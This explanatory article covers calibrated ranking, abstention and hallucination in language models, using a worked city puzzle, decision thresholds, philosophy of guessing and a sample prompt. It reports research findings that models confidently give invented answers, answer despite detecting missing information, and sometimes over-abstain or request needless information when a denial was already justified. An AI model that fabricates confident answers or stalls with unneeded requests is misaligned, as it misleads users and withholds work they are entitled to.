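# Calibrated ranking and abstention when language models guess

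## What it means for a model to guess, rank or answer "unknown"

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots use language models to answer questions, but many questions come with too little evidence to settle them. For example, a list of symptoms may fit two illnesses. The model can then guess one answer, rank several candidates (possible answers) by probability, or answer "unknown". Calibrated ranking means ordering the candidates with probabilities that match how often each turns out to be right. Abstention means giving no final answer. Both are responses to language models' tendency to produce confident and plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations.

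### One puzzle, three outputs

Suppose a user asks a model to name a city from three clues: it is a port near an ocean, it stands on steep hills, and funicular railways climb them. The model's probabilities are 0.45 for Lisbon, 0.25 for Porto, 0.10 for Valparaíso in Chile, and 0.20 for all other cities combined.

If the model commits, meaning it gives one final answer for someone to score or act on, it should name Lisbon. The user then has the best available guess, but the name alone doesn't show that the guess is more likely wrong than right, or that Porto is the next place to look.

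A ranked list gives the user all four probabilities. Lisbon and Porto together account for 0.70, so a clue that separates those two is probably more useful than another clue about hills. A user who has to buy a ticket today must still choose a city. The list can also mislead if it drops the "something else" entry. Rescaling the probabilities of the three named cities to add up to 1 would raise Lisbon from 0.45 to 0.56 without any new evidence.

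A model that answers "unknown" explicitly reports that the evidence does not settle the question. If the user asks whether the city is Lisbon, "no" would wrongly mean that the clues rule Lisbon out. Answering "unknown" keeps the user from acting on an answer with a 55% chance of being wrong, but it also leaves out most of what the model worked out. The user cannot tell this puzzle from one in which a hundred cities are equally likely. The model can avoid that loss by attaching its ranked list to the "unknown" verdict, just as it can attach the list to a final answer. Whether 0.45 is enough to commit depends on the commitment threshold, which is the probability of being right above which committing is better than abstaining. The threshold depends on how much harm an error would do.

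*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer. It counts a reply that declines and then offers a guess as partial abstention. The survey gives three grounds for abstaining. The question may be unanswerable, the model may have too little confidence in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Refusals over safety or privacy are a separate subject, since the model may be able to answer.

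### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, use the traditional comparison with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated model gives its leading candidate 0.45 in each of 20 puzzles like the city puzzle, that candidate should be right in about 9 of them. A single puzzle proves very little, because 0.45 for Lisbon may have been the right probability even if the city turns out to be Porto.

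Coverage is the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that commits on 40 puzzles out of 100 and gets 34 of them right has a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 6 in 40, or 15%. Dividing the six errors by all 100 puzzles would give only 6%, and this measure makes a model that rarely commits look more reliable than it is. Low coverage doesn't guarantee low selective risk. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model gave no answer to 63.2% of them and a wrong answer to 20.8%, so its coverage was 36.8% and its selective risk was about 57%.

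A calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose ten cities are equally often the answer to the puzzles, and a model ignores the clues and always gives each city a probability of 0.10. Each city is right one time in ten, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but the user learns nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gives every text equal probability would pass their calibration test without any knowledge of the language. They also object to using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error.

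The opposite fault is ranking the candidates well but giving them the wrong probabilities. If the model had given Lisbon 0.90, Porto 0.06, something else 0.03 and Valparaíso 0.01, the order would be the same as before, and a user who checks the candidates from the top down would lose nothing. But a user who commits to the leading candidate whenever its probability passes 0.80 would commit to Lisbon, and if the right figure was 0.45, would be wrong more than half the time in such cases. This fault is easier to repair. With enough past puzzles, someone can work out how often answers given 0.90 were right and substitute that frequency, though this correction can't help a model that ignores the clues.

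### Why a model answers when it lacks the fact

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none abstained.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge collection of text. They argue that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof compares generating text with classifying it, which looks easier.

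Every plausible text is either valid, and belongs to the set *V*, or an error, and belongs to the set *E*. A classifier has to tell the two apart in a test where half the items come from the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

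Each kind of misclassification then has a counterpart in what the model generates. Suppose an error lands above the cut-off. It makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, over twice as much. Or suppose some valid texts land below the cut-off. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. Valid texts can absorb only a little of that, because they are few and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest has to fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives

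$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the model and the training text in the total probability above the cut-off. In this sense, generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

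Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions, and training should make such a simple correction. Consistent with this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers to questions. Later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before answering each broke that calibration.

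The last step is to find facts that no classifier can get right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a program that can learn to sort photographs into cats and dogs but not by the pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. Similarly, if a birthday is absent from the training text, a classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so it misclassifies half of such cases on average. The inequality doubles the classifier's error rate, so the model's error rate is at least about as large as the share of questions whose answers it has never seen.

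A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that share from the training data alone. If 200 records out of 1,000 concern people who appear nowhere else in the collection, the chance that the next record concerns somebody new is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues call the proportion of such one-off facts the singleton rate, sr. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

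where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which for a birthday is 364. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of them. The "about" depends on the amount of data. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration the formula gives a floor of roughly 18%, and with one million only about 8%.

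Putting "I don't know" into the training text does not remove the floor on the error rate. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is almost at that floor. The model memorises every answer it has seen. For any other question, it abstains exactly as often as "I don't know" follows that question in the training text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It has learned how often people write "I don't know", but not to recognise when it lacks the fact itself.

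Several of the assumptions favour the model. The training text is free of errors, each fact has a single wording, and users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The most important assumption is arbitrariness, meaning that the answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. Birthdays come close to meeting it, but the city puzzle does not, because hills and funiculars are clues to the answer and a model can do far better than chance on a puzzle it has never met. The singleton rate also leaves some errors unexplained. For example, models are known for inventing references, even though authors and publishers mention most publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because neural networks store titles poorly.

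Miao and Kearns tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. In very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, the error rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%. This is half as steep as predicted, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. They also trained small, older models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training made T5-small less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by about 40%. In GPT-2 models, hallucinations fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early, so the result is better read as support for the role of δ than as a method for reducing hallucinations.

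Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that being badly calibrated is not enough for a model to avoid false statements. They work in an earlier version of the framework, without prompts or abstentions, and assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under those conditions, any model that produces statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, and more data alone does not prevent this.

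A model that may abstain can avoid the lower bound on errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a trivial example, a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never errs. The inequality still holds, but δ is so large that the bound disappears, because the system abstains far more often than any training text does. The system is therefore miscalibrated in the sense that its output does not match that text, but it can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense. When a user asks for a stranger's birthday, it can answer "unknown" and still assign each date a probability of 1 in 365. Training after pretraining could teach a language model to do the same, though most tests give no credit for abstaining and so reward guessing.

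Models also give wrong answers for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of the errors, the first word-pieces that could begin the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2, and this share rose with model size. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and other possible openings had a combined probability of about 0.50, but the model produced "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because its probability of 0.31 was higher than that of any single correct opening. Ranking answers instead of word-pieces would have put the cathedral first.

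The range of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the model had the answer. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model began with a piece that fit the correct answer but completed it wrongly, as when "Adam" led to Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favoured Adam Smith. The clear-cut cases, like the cathedral, make up 3% to 10% of all errors. Still, Yeom and colleagues summarise *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) as similarly finding that even frontier models fail more often at recalling facts than at storing them.

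### Missing knowledge, missing evidence and questions with no answer

An "unknown" verdict can call for different next steps depending on the reason for it. Suppose the user adds a fourth clue, that the city's best-known dish is the francesinha. This identifies the city for anyone who knows that the sandwich comes from Porto. A model that doesn't know this needs to search or consult a better-informed source. Asking the user for more clues would waste their time.

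With only the original three clues, nobody could name the city for certain, because the prompt lacks evidence. The useful response is to ask for the missing clue, or to give the ranked list and show which clue would distinguish the top candidates. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) isolates this situation by deleting one example from each of a set of solvable linguistic puzzles, so that the solvable and unsolvable versions differ only in that example. In practice, missing evidence is easy to confuse with a model's failure to use the evidence it has, because a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) separates the two, and cites work by Joren and colleagues in which language models could often judge directly whether the context was sufficient.

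Other questions have no answer. If the user asks which Portuguese city on the Mediterranean has the most funiculars, the model should correct the premise, since Portugal has no Mediterranean coast. A practical test from *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) is whether more context would make the question answerable. If it would, the question was underspecified, and if it wouldn't, waiting for evidence is pointless. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also separates questions with no valid answer from questions with several equally defensible ones, and recommends abstaining on both. The model is right not to name a single answer when several qualify, but if the user wants "the" hilly port with funiculars and three cities fit, a list of all three is more useful than a bare "unknown".

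A closed set of options can create the same problem artificially. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each question twice, once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place. In the second version, the question is still answerable, but none of the listed options is correct. The benchmark's term for picking one anyway is a "false commitment". A ranked list guards against this only if it keeps some probability for "something else".

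Models have handled these distinctions badly. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Larger models did little better, and additional training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models may recognise that a question lacks essential information, but carry on reasoning and give a definite answer anyway. Plain reinforcement learning raised the rates of both detection and abstention, but a clear gap between them remained.

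## Setting the cost of a wrong answer and the confidence needed to commit

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, where *L* is the error penalty. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, committing to it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This beats the 0 points for abstaining when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the commitment threshold, *t*. In the city puzzle, Lisbon has a probability of 0.45, so naming it is worth 0.45 − 0.55*L*. That falls below zero once *L* passes about 0.82.

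| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for naming Lisbon | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Lisbon |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | "unknown" |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.20 | "unknown" |
| 9 | 0.90 | −4.50 | "unknown" |

When the threshold is below 0.5, more than one candidate can pass it. At *L* = 0.25, for instance, *t* is 0.20, and both Lisbon and Porto pass. The model should then name the more probable one.

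Kalai and colleagues, who used these four penalties in their tests, created the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns *t*, and an error earns 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns these into 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), which equals −*L*. Rescaling every score in the same way cannot change which choice is best. At *L* = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 and naming Lisbon earns 0.45 on average, so answering "unknown" is still better. They preferred this version because its rule is simpler to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

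### Chow's reject rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described this rule for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes. In the simplest version, an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection, meaning no decision, has a smaller penalty ε. The system should reject an input whenever the probability that its best label is wrong exceeds ε. Compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1 + *L* points and abstaining loses 1, so ε is 1/(1 + *L*) and Chow's rule gives the same threshold *t*.

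Sometimes nobody can put errors and abstentions on one scale, for example when an error harms a patient and an abstention takes an hour of a doctor's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) analyse two alternatives in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. An operator can set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which is to answer when the risk of error is below a cut-off, abstain when it is above, and if necessary choose at random when it is at the cut-off. To follow this strategy, a model only has to rank questions correctly from safest to riskiest, because the operator can find the cut-off from past results.

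A target for selective risk is more permissive than a threshold that looks similar. Suppose a model is 99% likely to be right on half its questions and 85% likely on the other half. If it answers all of them, 8% of its answers are wrong, which meets a target of 10%. With *L* = 9, it should abstain on the harder half, because 0.85 is below the threshold of 0.90. The target allows good results on easy questions to make up for errors on hard ones, so users who ask the hard ones get wrong answers 15% of the time.

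A fixed penalty also requires accurate probabilities. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 how their answers to short factual questions would be scored. At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A model with accurate probabilities could have avoided this by abstaining whenever its probability of being correct was below *t*.

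### What a list is worth

A list of Lisbon and Porto contains the answer with probability 0.70. Let *v* be the points it earns when it does, and let it lose *L* points when it doesn't. On average it earns 0.70*v* − 0.30*L*. With *L* = 1 and *v* = 0.6, that is 0.12, which beats both "unknown" at 0 and Lisbon alone at −0.10. Other values give other winners:

| Error penalty *L* | Lisbon alone | The list wins if *v* is above | Otherwise the winner is |
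|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.64 | Lisbon |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.46 | Lisbon |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.43 | "unknown" |
| 2 | −0.65 | 0.86 | "unknown" |
| 3 | −1.20 | no value up to 1 | "unknown" |

The two-city list helps most when naming one city is close to breaking even. At *L* = 0.82, it is the best option even if its value when it contains the answer, *v*, is as low as 0.35. Above *L* = 2.33, it is worse than abstaining even if the user finds it as good as a single correct answer, because its 0.70 chance of containing the answer is then below the threshold. Adding Valparaíso would raise that chance to 0.80, but a longer list is usually less useful. At *L* = 1, the three-city list beats the two-city list (at *v* = 0.6) only if it is worth more than 0.40 when it contains the answer.

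The right value of *v* depends on what the user can do with the list. A user who must act at once and knows no more than the model will pick Lisbon, and gains nothing from seeing Porto on the list. A user who remembers eating a francesinha on the trip will pick Porto immediately, so the list is worth almost as much to them as the correct answer.

Checking makes a larger difference. Suppose the user can reliably check a city for a deduction of 0.2 points and won't act on an unchecked one. Checking Lisbon and then, if necessary, Porto takes 1.55 checks on average and finds the answer 70% of the time, so the list is worth 0.70 − 0.31 = 0.39 points. The error penalty doesn't apply, because the user never acts on a wrong city. Starting with Porto would take 1.75 checks on average, so it's better to list Lisbon first. Another check is worthwhile if the next city's chance of being right, given that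 the earlier ones were wrong, is greater than the deduction. For Valparaíso that chance is 0.10/0.30, or one in three, so the user should check it too.

### Guessing as a trade between accuracy and informativeness

So far someone has had to supply *v*. Philosophers have proposed formulas for how the value of a guess should fall as it covers more possibilities. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives the example of Latif, who must choose between four law schools. Past applicants with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, although it is more probable (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%).

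They explain this by saying that people who guess want to be right but also want to narrow down the possibilities. "Somewhere" is certain to be true and tells nobody anything. Their formula for the expected value of a guess is

$$P \times J^{\,s}$$

where *P* is the probability that the guess is true, *s* is the share of possible answers it rules out, and *J*, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. "Yale" rules out three schools of four, so its *s* is 0.75. It is the best guess when *J* is above 10.25. "Yale or Harvard" is best between 2.80 and 10.25, the top three schools between 1.67 and 2.80, and all four below that. No value of *J* favours "Yale, Stanford or NYU", since replacing NYU with Harvard makes the guess more probable and no less informative. A good list therefore takes candidates from the top of the ranking without skipping any, and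 *J* only determines where it stops.

In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the general idea but objects that the formula depends on irrelevant alternatives. In the city puzzle, if "something else" counts as one possible answer, "Lisbon" beats "Lisbon or Porto" when *J* is above about 5.9. If "something else" is split into 20 cities with a probability of 1% each, *J* has to be above about 26,000, even though the probabilities of Lisbon and Porto haven't changed. Skipper replaces *s* with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of possible answers to the number in the guess. "Lisbon" then wins when *J* is above about 1.9, however many cities "something else" is split into.

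Skipper's formula also has a neutral point, at *J* ≈ 2.72, where all guesses about a fair coin or a fair die are equally good. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula has no such point. At *J* = 4, "heads" is as good as "heads or tails", but the best guess about a die names four numbers. At Skipper's neutral point, a correct list of two is worth half as much as a correct single answer, and a correct list of three is worth a third as much. These are reasonable defaults for *v* when nobody knows how the user will use the list. The 0.6 in the example above gives the list slightly more credit.

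A drawback of the change is that if three horses have winning chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, Skipper's formula never makes the top two the best guess, because the third horse adds almost as much probability as the second. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, avoid choosing a formula. They call a guess permissible if no other guess is better in probability or specificity without being worse in the other. In Latif's case, this again allows the top one, two, three or four schools. This leaves the length of the list open, which is fine for a model that can show the whole ranking and let the user decide where to cut it.

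Isaac Levi proposed a simpler rule in 1967, which Dorst and Mandelkern describe as the closest precedent for theirs. The value of a guess is its probability minus *q*/*n* for each candidate it includes, where *n* is the number of possible answers and *q*, between 0 and 1, measures boldness. The best list therefore contains the candidates whose probability is above *q*/*n*. With the four entries of the city puzzle and *q* = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.225, so the list is Lisbon and Porto. If "something else" is split into 20 cities, the cut-off falls to 0.039 and the list also includes Valparaíso. Levi's rule is easy to apply, but it also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities.

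Dorst and Mandelkern's formula and Skipper's both give every false guess a value of zero, so they describe guessing at *L* = 0. This is why "Yale" can be a good guess at 38%. That doesn't justify acting on the guess when being wrong would lose money, for example by putting down a deposit on a flat near Yale.

Whether a model should commit also depends on how the question is worded. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that the best guess to a "which" question can conflict with the best guess to a yes/no question. Lisbon is the best answer to "Which city is it?", but its probability is only 0.45, so the best answer to "Is it Lisbon?" is no. At *L* = 1, answering "no" earns 0.10 on average, while naming Lisbon loses 0.10. With the same evidence, a model can therefore be right to answer the yes/no question and abstain on the "which" question, although "no" is much less informative.

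### Suspending judgement until the evidence suffices

In a different tradition, W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In one of his examples, reproduced on Pepperdine University's page *The Will to Believe*, a group of agitators publicly accuses prominent citizens of grave wrongs. An official inquiry finds that the citizens are innocent and that the agitators could easily have discovered this. The example is persuasive partly because the error seriously harms other people.

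William James replied that leaving a question open is also a decision, "attended with the same risk of losing the truth". *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) shows how to calculate when to believe a claim. If a true belief has value *R* and a false one has value −*W*, with *W* greater than *R*, one should believe a claim only when its probability reaches *W*/(*R* + *W*). Setting *R* = 1 and *W* = *L* gives the commitment threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*), and on this reading Clifford and James disagree about how large *L* should be.

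The same work considers someone who has no probabilities and looks only at the best and worst outcomes. If an error is three times as bad as a truth is good, this person should believe the claim only if they give the best outcome more than three-quarters of the weight. Three-quarters is also the threshold at *L* = 3, but here it measures optimism and doesn't depend on evidence. A model with no usable probabilities is in a similar position, so an operator who makes it answer anyway is choosing how optimistic to be.

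Philosophers of science have argued over whether the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis should depend on practical consequences. Richard Rudner held that it must, because no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough given the harm an error would do. Levi, in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, examined the related view that accepting a hypothesis is just acting on it in pursuit of some goal. According to the philosopher Robert Audi, Levi answered Rudner by separating accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, explains that Levi still saw acceptance as a decision that weighs scientific benefits, such as simplicity and explanatory power, against the risk of error, and that suspending judgement is always an option.

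Richard Jeffrey gave another reply to Rudner, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and not decide whether to accept them. This is the best argument for having a model give a ranked list with probabilities. The model usually lacks information about what the user will do with the answer, so it cannot determine *L*, whereas a user who sees 0.45 for Lisbon can apply their own threshold. The argument is weaker when software acts on the first item automatically or users don't read the numbers, because someone then has to build a threshold into the system.

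In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) asks what suspending judgement adds to not believing. Insufficient evidence is a reason not to believe an answer, but suspending judgement must involve more than that, since even a rock lacks beliefs. She argues that someone who suspends judgement keeps the question open and stays alert to information that could settle it. Suspending judgement is as misplaced as investigating when the question rests on a false premise. For example, someone who knows that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari shouldn't suspend judgement about its colour. Friedman expects more resistance to the claim that everyone who suspends judgement is inquiring than to its converse.

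If she is right, an "unknown" verdict should leave the question open. A person can still guess "probably Lisbon" and go on looking for clues. The conflict arises when the model or the user treats the guess as final.

### Estimating the error penalty

*L* is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a correct one, both measured against what would happen if the model said "unknown". If naming the right city saves a traveller €40 worth of searching and a wrong answer wastes a €200 ticket, then *L* = 5 and *t* = 0.83, so the model should not commit to Lisbon with a confidence of 0.45.

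Whether an error can be reversed often matters more than how bad it first looks. If the traveller can return the ticket for a €20 fee, *L* drops to 0.5 and *t* to 0.33, so the model should name Lisbon.

Checking has a similar effect. Suppose the ticket is non-refundable, but the traveller spends €4 on a check that catches nine errors in ten. The gain from a correct answer becomes €36 and the average loss from a wrong one becomes €24, so *t* is 0.40 and Lisbon passes. If the check catches only half the errors, the average loss is €104 and *t* rises to 0.74. An operator who overestimates how often users catch errors can set the threshold far too low, so it's safer to measure the rate than to assume it.

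The people who benefit from an answer may also not be the ones harmed by an error, as in Clifford's example. A user who wants a name quickly has little reason to count the harm to a person wrongly accused, so an operator who asks only users how much they mind errors will underestimate *L*.

The right penalty may differ between questions, and even between errors on the same question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. With a lift, the direction of the error also matters. Suppose the limit is eight people with probability 0.6 and six with probability 0.4. If overstating it loses 10 points and understating it loses 1, answering "eight" loses 4 points on average and answering "six" loses 0.6, so the less probable answer is better. Under the general version of Chow's rule, the model finds the answer with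 the lowest expected loss, then compares that loss with the loss from abstaining.

An estimate of *L* seldom has to be precise. Any value above 0.82 gives the same decision about Lisbon, so it doesn't matter there whether *L* is 2 or 5. People who find it hard to estimate *L* directly can instead say how sure they would need to be before acting. Someone who would need to be 80% sure is using *L* = 0.8/0.2 = 4.

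### When guessing is better than abstaining

The calculations so far treat abstaining as free. If it costs *A* points, for example because a delay does harm, the threshold falls to

$$t = \frac{L-A}{1+L}$$

At *L* = 1, a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40, and naming Lisbon becomes the better choice. If the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for an error, the model should always give its best answer. An ambulance dispatcher with a partial address is in roughly this position, since sending nobody may be as bad as sending the crew to the wrong street.

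A forced choice leads to the same result. If the traveller has to buy a ticket today, an "unknown" verdict only means they choose without the model's help.

A guess can also show what to test next, though a ranked list does this at least as well and is harder to mistake for a final answer. If the traveller checks Lisbon and rules it out, Porto's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Whether to wait for the test result is a separate question.

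Abstaining also throws away correct answers. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so about a third of the answers it withheld would have been right. The share was about 29% for Grok 4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 19% for GPT-5. The method breaks even when *t* equals this share, so it helped all four models at *L* = 1, where *t* is 0.50, and hurt them at *L* = 0.

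Anyone can run the same test on a model that seems too cautious by asking for its best guess on the questions where it abstained and measuring the share of guesses that are right. If the share is above *t*, the model is abstaining too often. A share below *t* is less conclusive, because the average can be below *t* even when there is a group of questions that the model should have answered.

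## Instructing a model to list candidates or answer "unknown"

A commitment threshold has no effect until someone writes it into the instructions or into the software that reads the model's output. This prompt for the city puzzle sets the error penalty at 1, so the threshold is 0.50:

> 1. Which city do the clues describe? Exactly one city is correct.
> 2. Use the clues and your general knowledge of cities. The clues are true but incomplete. Clues: it is a port near an ocean; it stands on steep hills; funicular railways climb the hills.
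> 3. List up to five different cities, most probable first, one per line. Leave out any city with a probability below 0.05.
> 4. Give a probability to each city and to "something else". The probabilities must add up to 1.
> 5. After the list, write one line: either "ANSWER:" followed by one city, or "UNKNOWN". Write UNKNOWN if and only if no city has a probability above 0.50.
> 6. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and UNKNOWN earns 0.
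> 7. Name one missing fact that could change your verdict, and say how.

With the probabilities used so far, the output should list Lisbon (0.45), Porto (0.25), Valparaíso (0.10) and something else (0.20), followed by UNKNOWN. Nobody has tested this exact prompt, but researchers have tested most of its parts.

### The question and the evidence

Line 1 prevents the model from answering a different question. "Is it Lisbon?" would invite a "no", and "Where is this?" would allow "Portugal". The second sentence prevents the model from offering Lisbon and Porto as joint answers. That sentence belongs in the prompt only if it is true, and if several cities could be correct, the prompt should ask for all of them.

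Line 2 specifies what information the model may use. This puzzle can't be solved without outside knowledge, whereas a question about a contract might need the opposite instruction, to use only the document. The line also keeps the model from reading too much into what the clues leave out. For example, none of the clues is about a river, though Lisbon stands on the Tagus and Porto on the Douro. That omission means little if the clues are only a selection, but if they listed every body of water in or beside the city, it would rule out both cities and raise Valparaíso's probability from 0.10 to at least 0.33.

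### Why "unknown" is different from "false"

A missing fact means "no" only if the record is complete; otherwise, the question stays open. For example, someone missing from the full passenger list is not on the flight.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models follow a stated rule about missing facts. In one scenario, software may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F, a piece of software, has passed its tests, but the record contains nothing about approval. Models must decide whether it may go live under each of three rules. The correct answer is "unknown" if the record is incomplete and "false" if every missing fact counts as false. Under the third rule, the record is complete for only some kinds of fact, so the answer depends on whether permission to go live is one of them.

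Six models answered between 71% and 99.9% of the 960 questions correctly. These figures overstate the weaker models' ability, because many questions have the same answer under every rule. A program that answered "unknown" whenever a fact was missing would score 70%. In the 192 scenarios where the rule affects the answer, the models got between 18% (Llama 4 Scout) and 99% (Llama 4 Maverick) right under all three rules. Maverick's near-perfect result suggests that the questions are clear.

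The stronger of the other models mostly erred by answering "unknown" too often. When the record was complete only for some kinds of fact, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 were right every time the correct answer was "unknown", but only 62% and 57% of the time when it was "false". In a version where the model had to act by approving a request, denying it or asking for more information, five of the six models asked for information in 21% to 46% of the cases where the rule already justified a denial.

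Models tend to make the opposite error when they have to work out whether a record is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on pairs of questions with identical facts. In one pair, the model sees three paper titles from a conference and must decide whether the conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. None of the three titles contains the phrase. The correct answer is "no" if the titles come from the conference's "master index" and "unknown" if they come from its "highlights digest".

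Without an explanation of this rule, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B wrongly answered "no" to 37%, 41% and 76% of the questions whose correct answer was "unknown". The models did best when the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the evidence stated whether it was complete. They then got both questions right in 95% to 100% of pairs. With the same prompt, but with only a name such as "highlights digest" to indicate whether the evidence was complete, they got both right in 6% to 15% of pairs. Line 2 therefore states explicitly that the clues are incomplete.

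### How many candidates to ask for

Line 3 prevents a list that is too short to show the alternatives or too long to use. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) studied ranked lists for medical questions in *SINGLE ANSWER IS NOT ENOUGH*, including lists from models trained to reason about medicine. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones, then asked for either a short answer or a ranked list. For 13 of the 15 existing models they prompted, the list contained the correct answer more often than the short answer was correct.

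Gemini 2.5 Pro's short answers were right 49% of the time, and its lists, which averaged 3.4 items, contained the correct answer 68% of the time. Lists are expected to do better on this measure because they have more chances to be right, but listing alternatives could also make the top answer worse. The study also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a list 1 point if the correct answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is missing. Gemini's average was 0.59. Since a correct answer below first place earns at most half a point, the first item must have been right on at least 49% of questions. Listing alternatives therefore did not make Gemini's top answer less accurate.

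Without a stated limit, most models listed two to five items, but MedGemma 4B averaged 95. When the researchers also told it to reason step by step, the average rose to 483, with many repeats. The step-by-step instruction also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's list accuracy from 63% to 27%, so it is worth testing before adding it to a prompt. The limit of five and the word "different" in line 3 are simple safeguards against long, repetitive lists.

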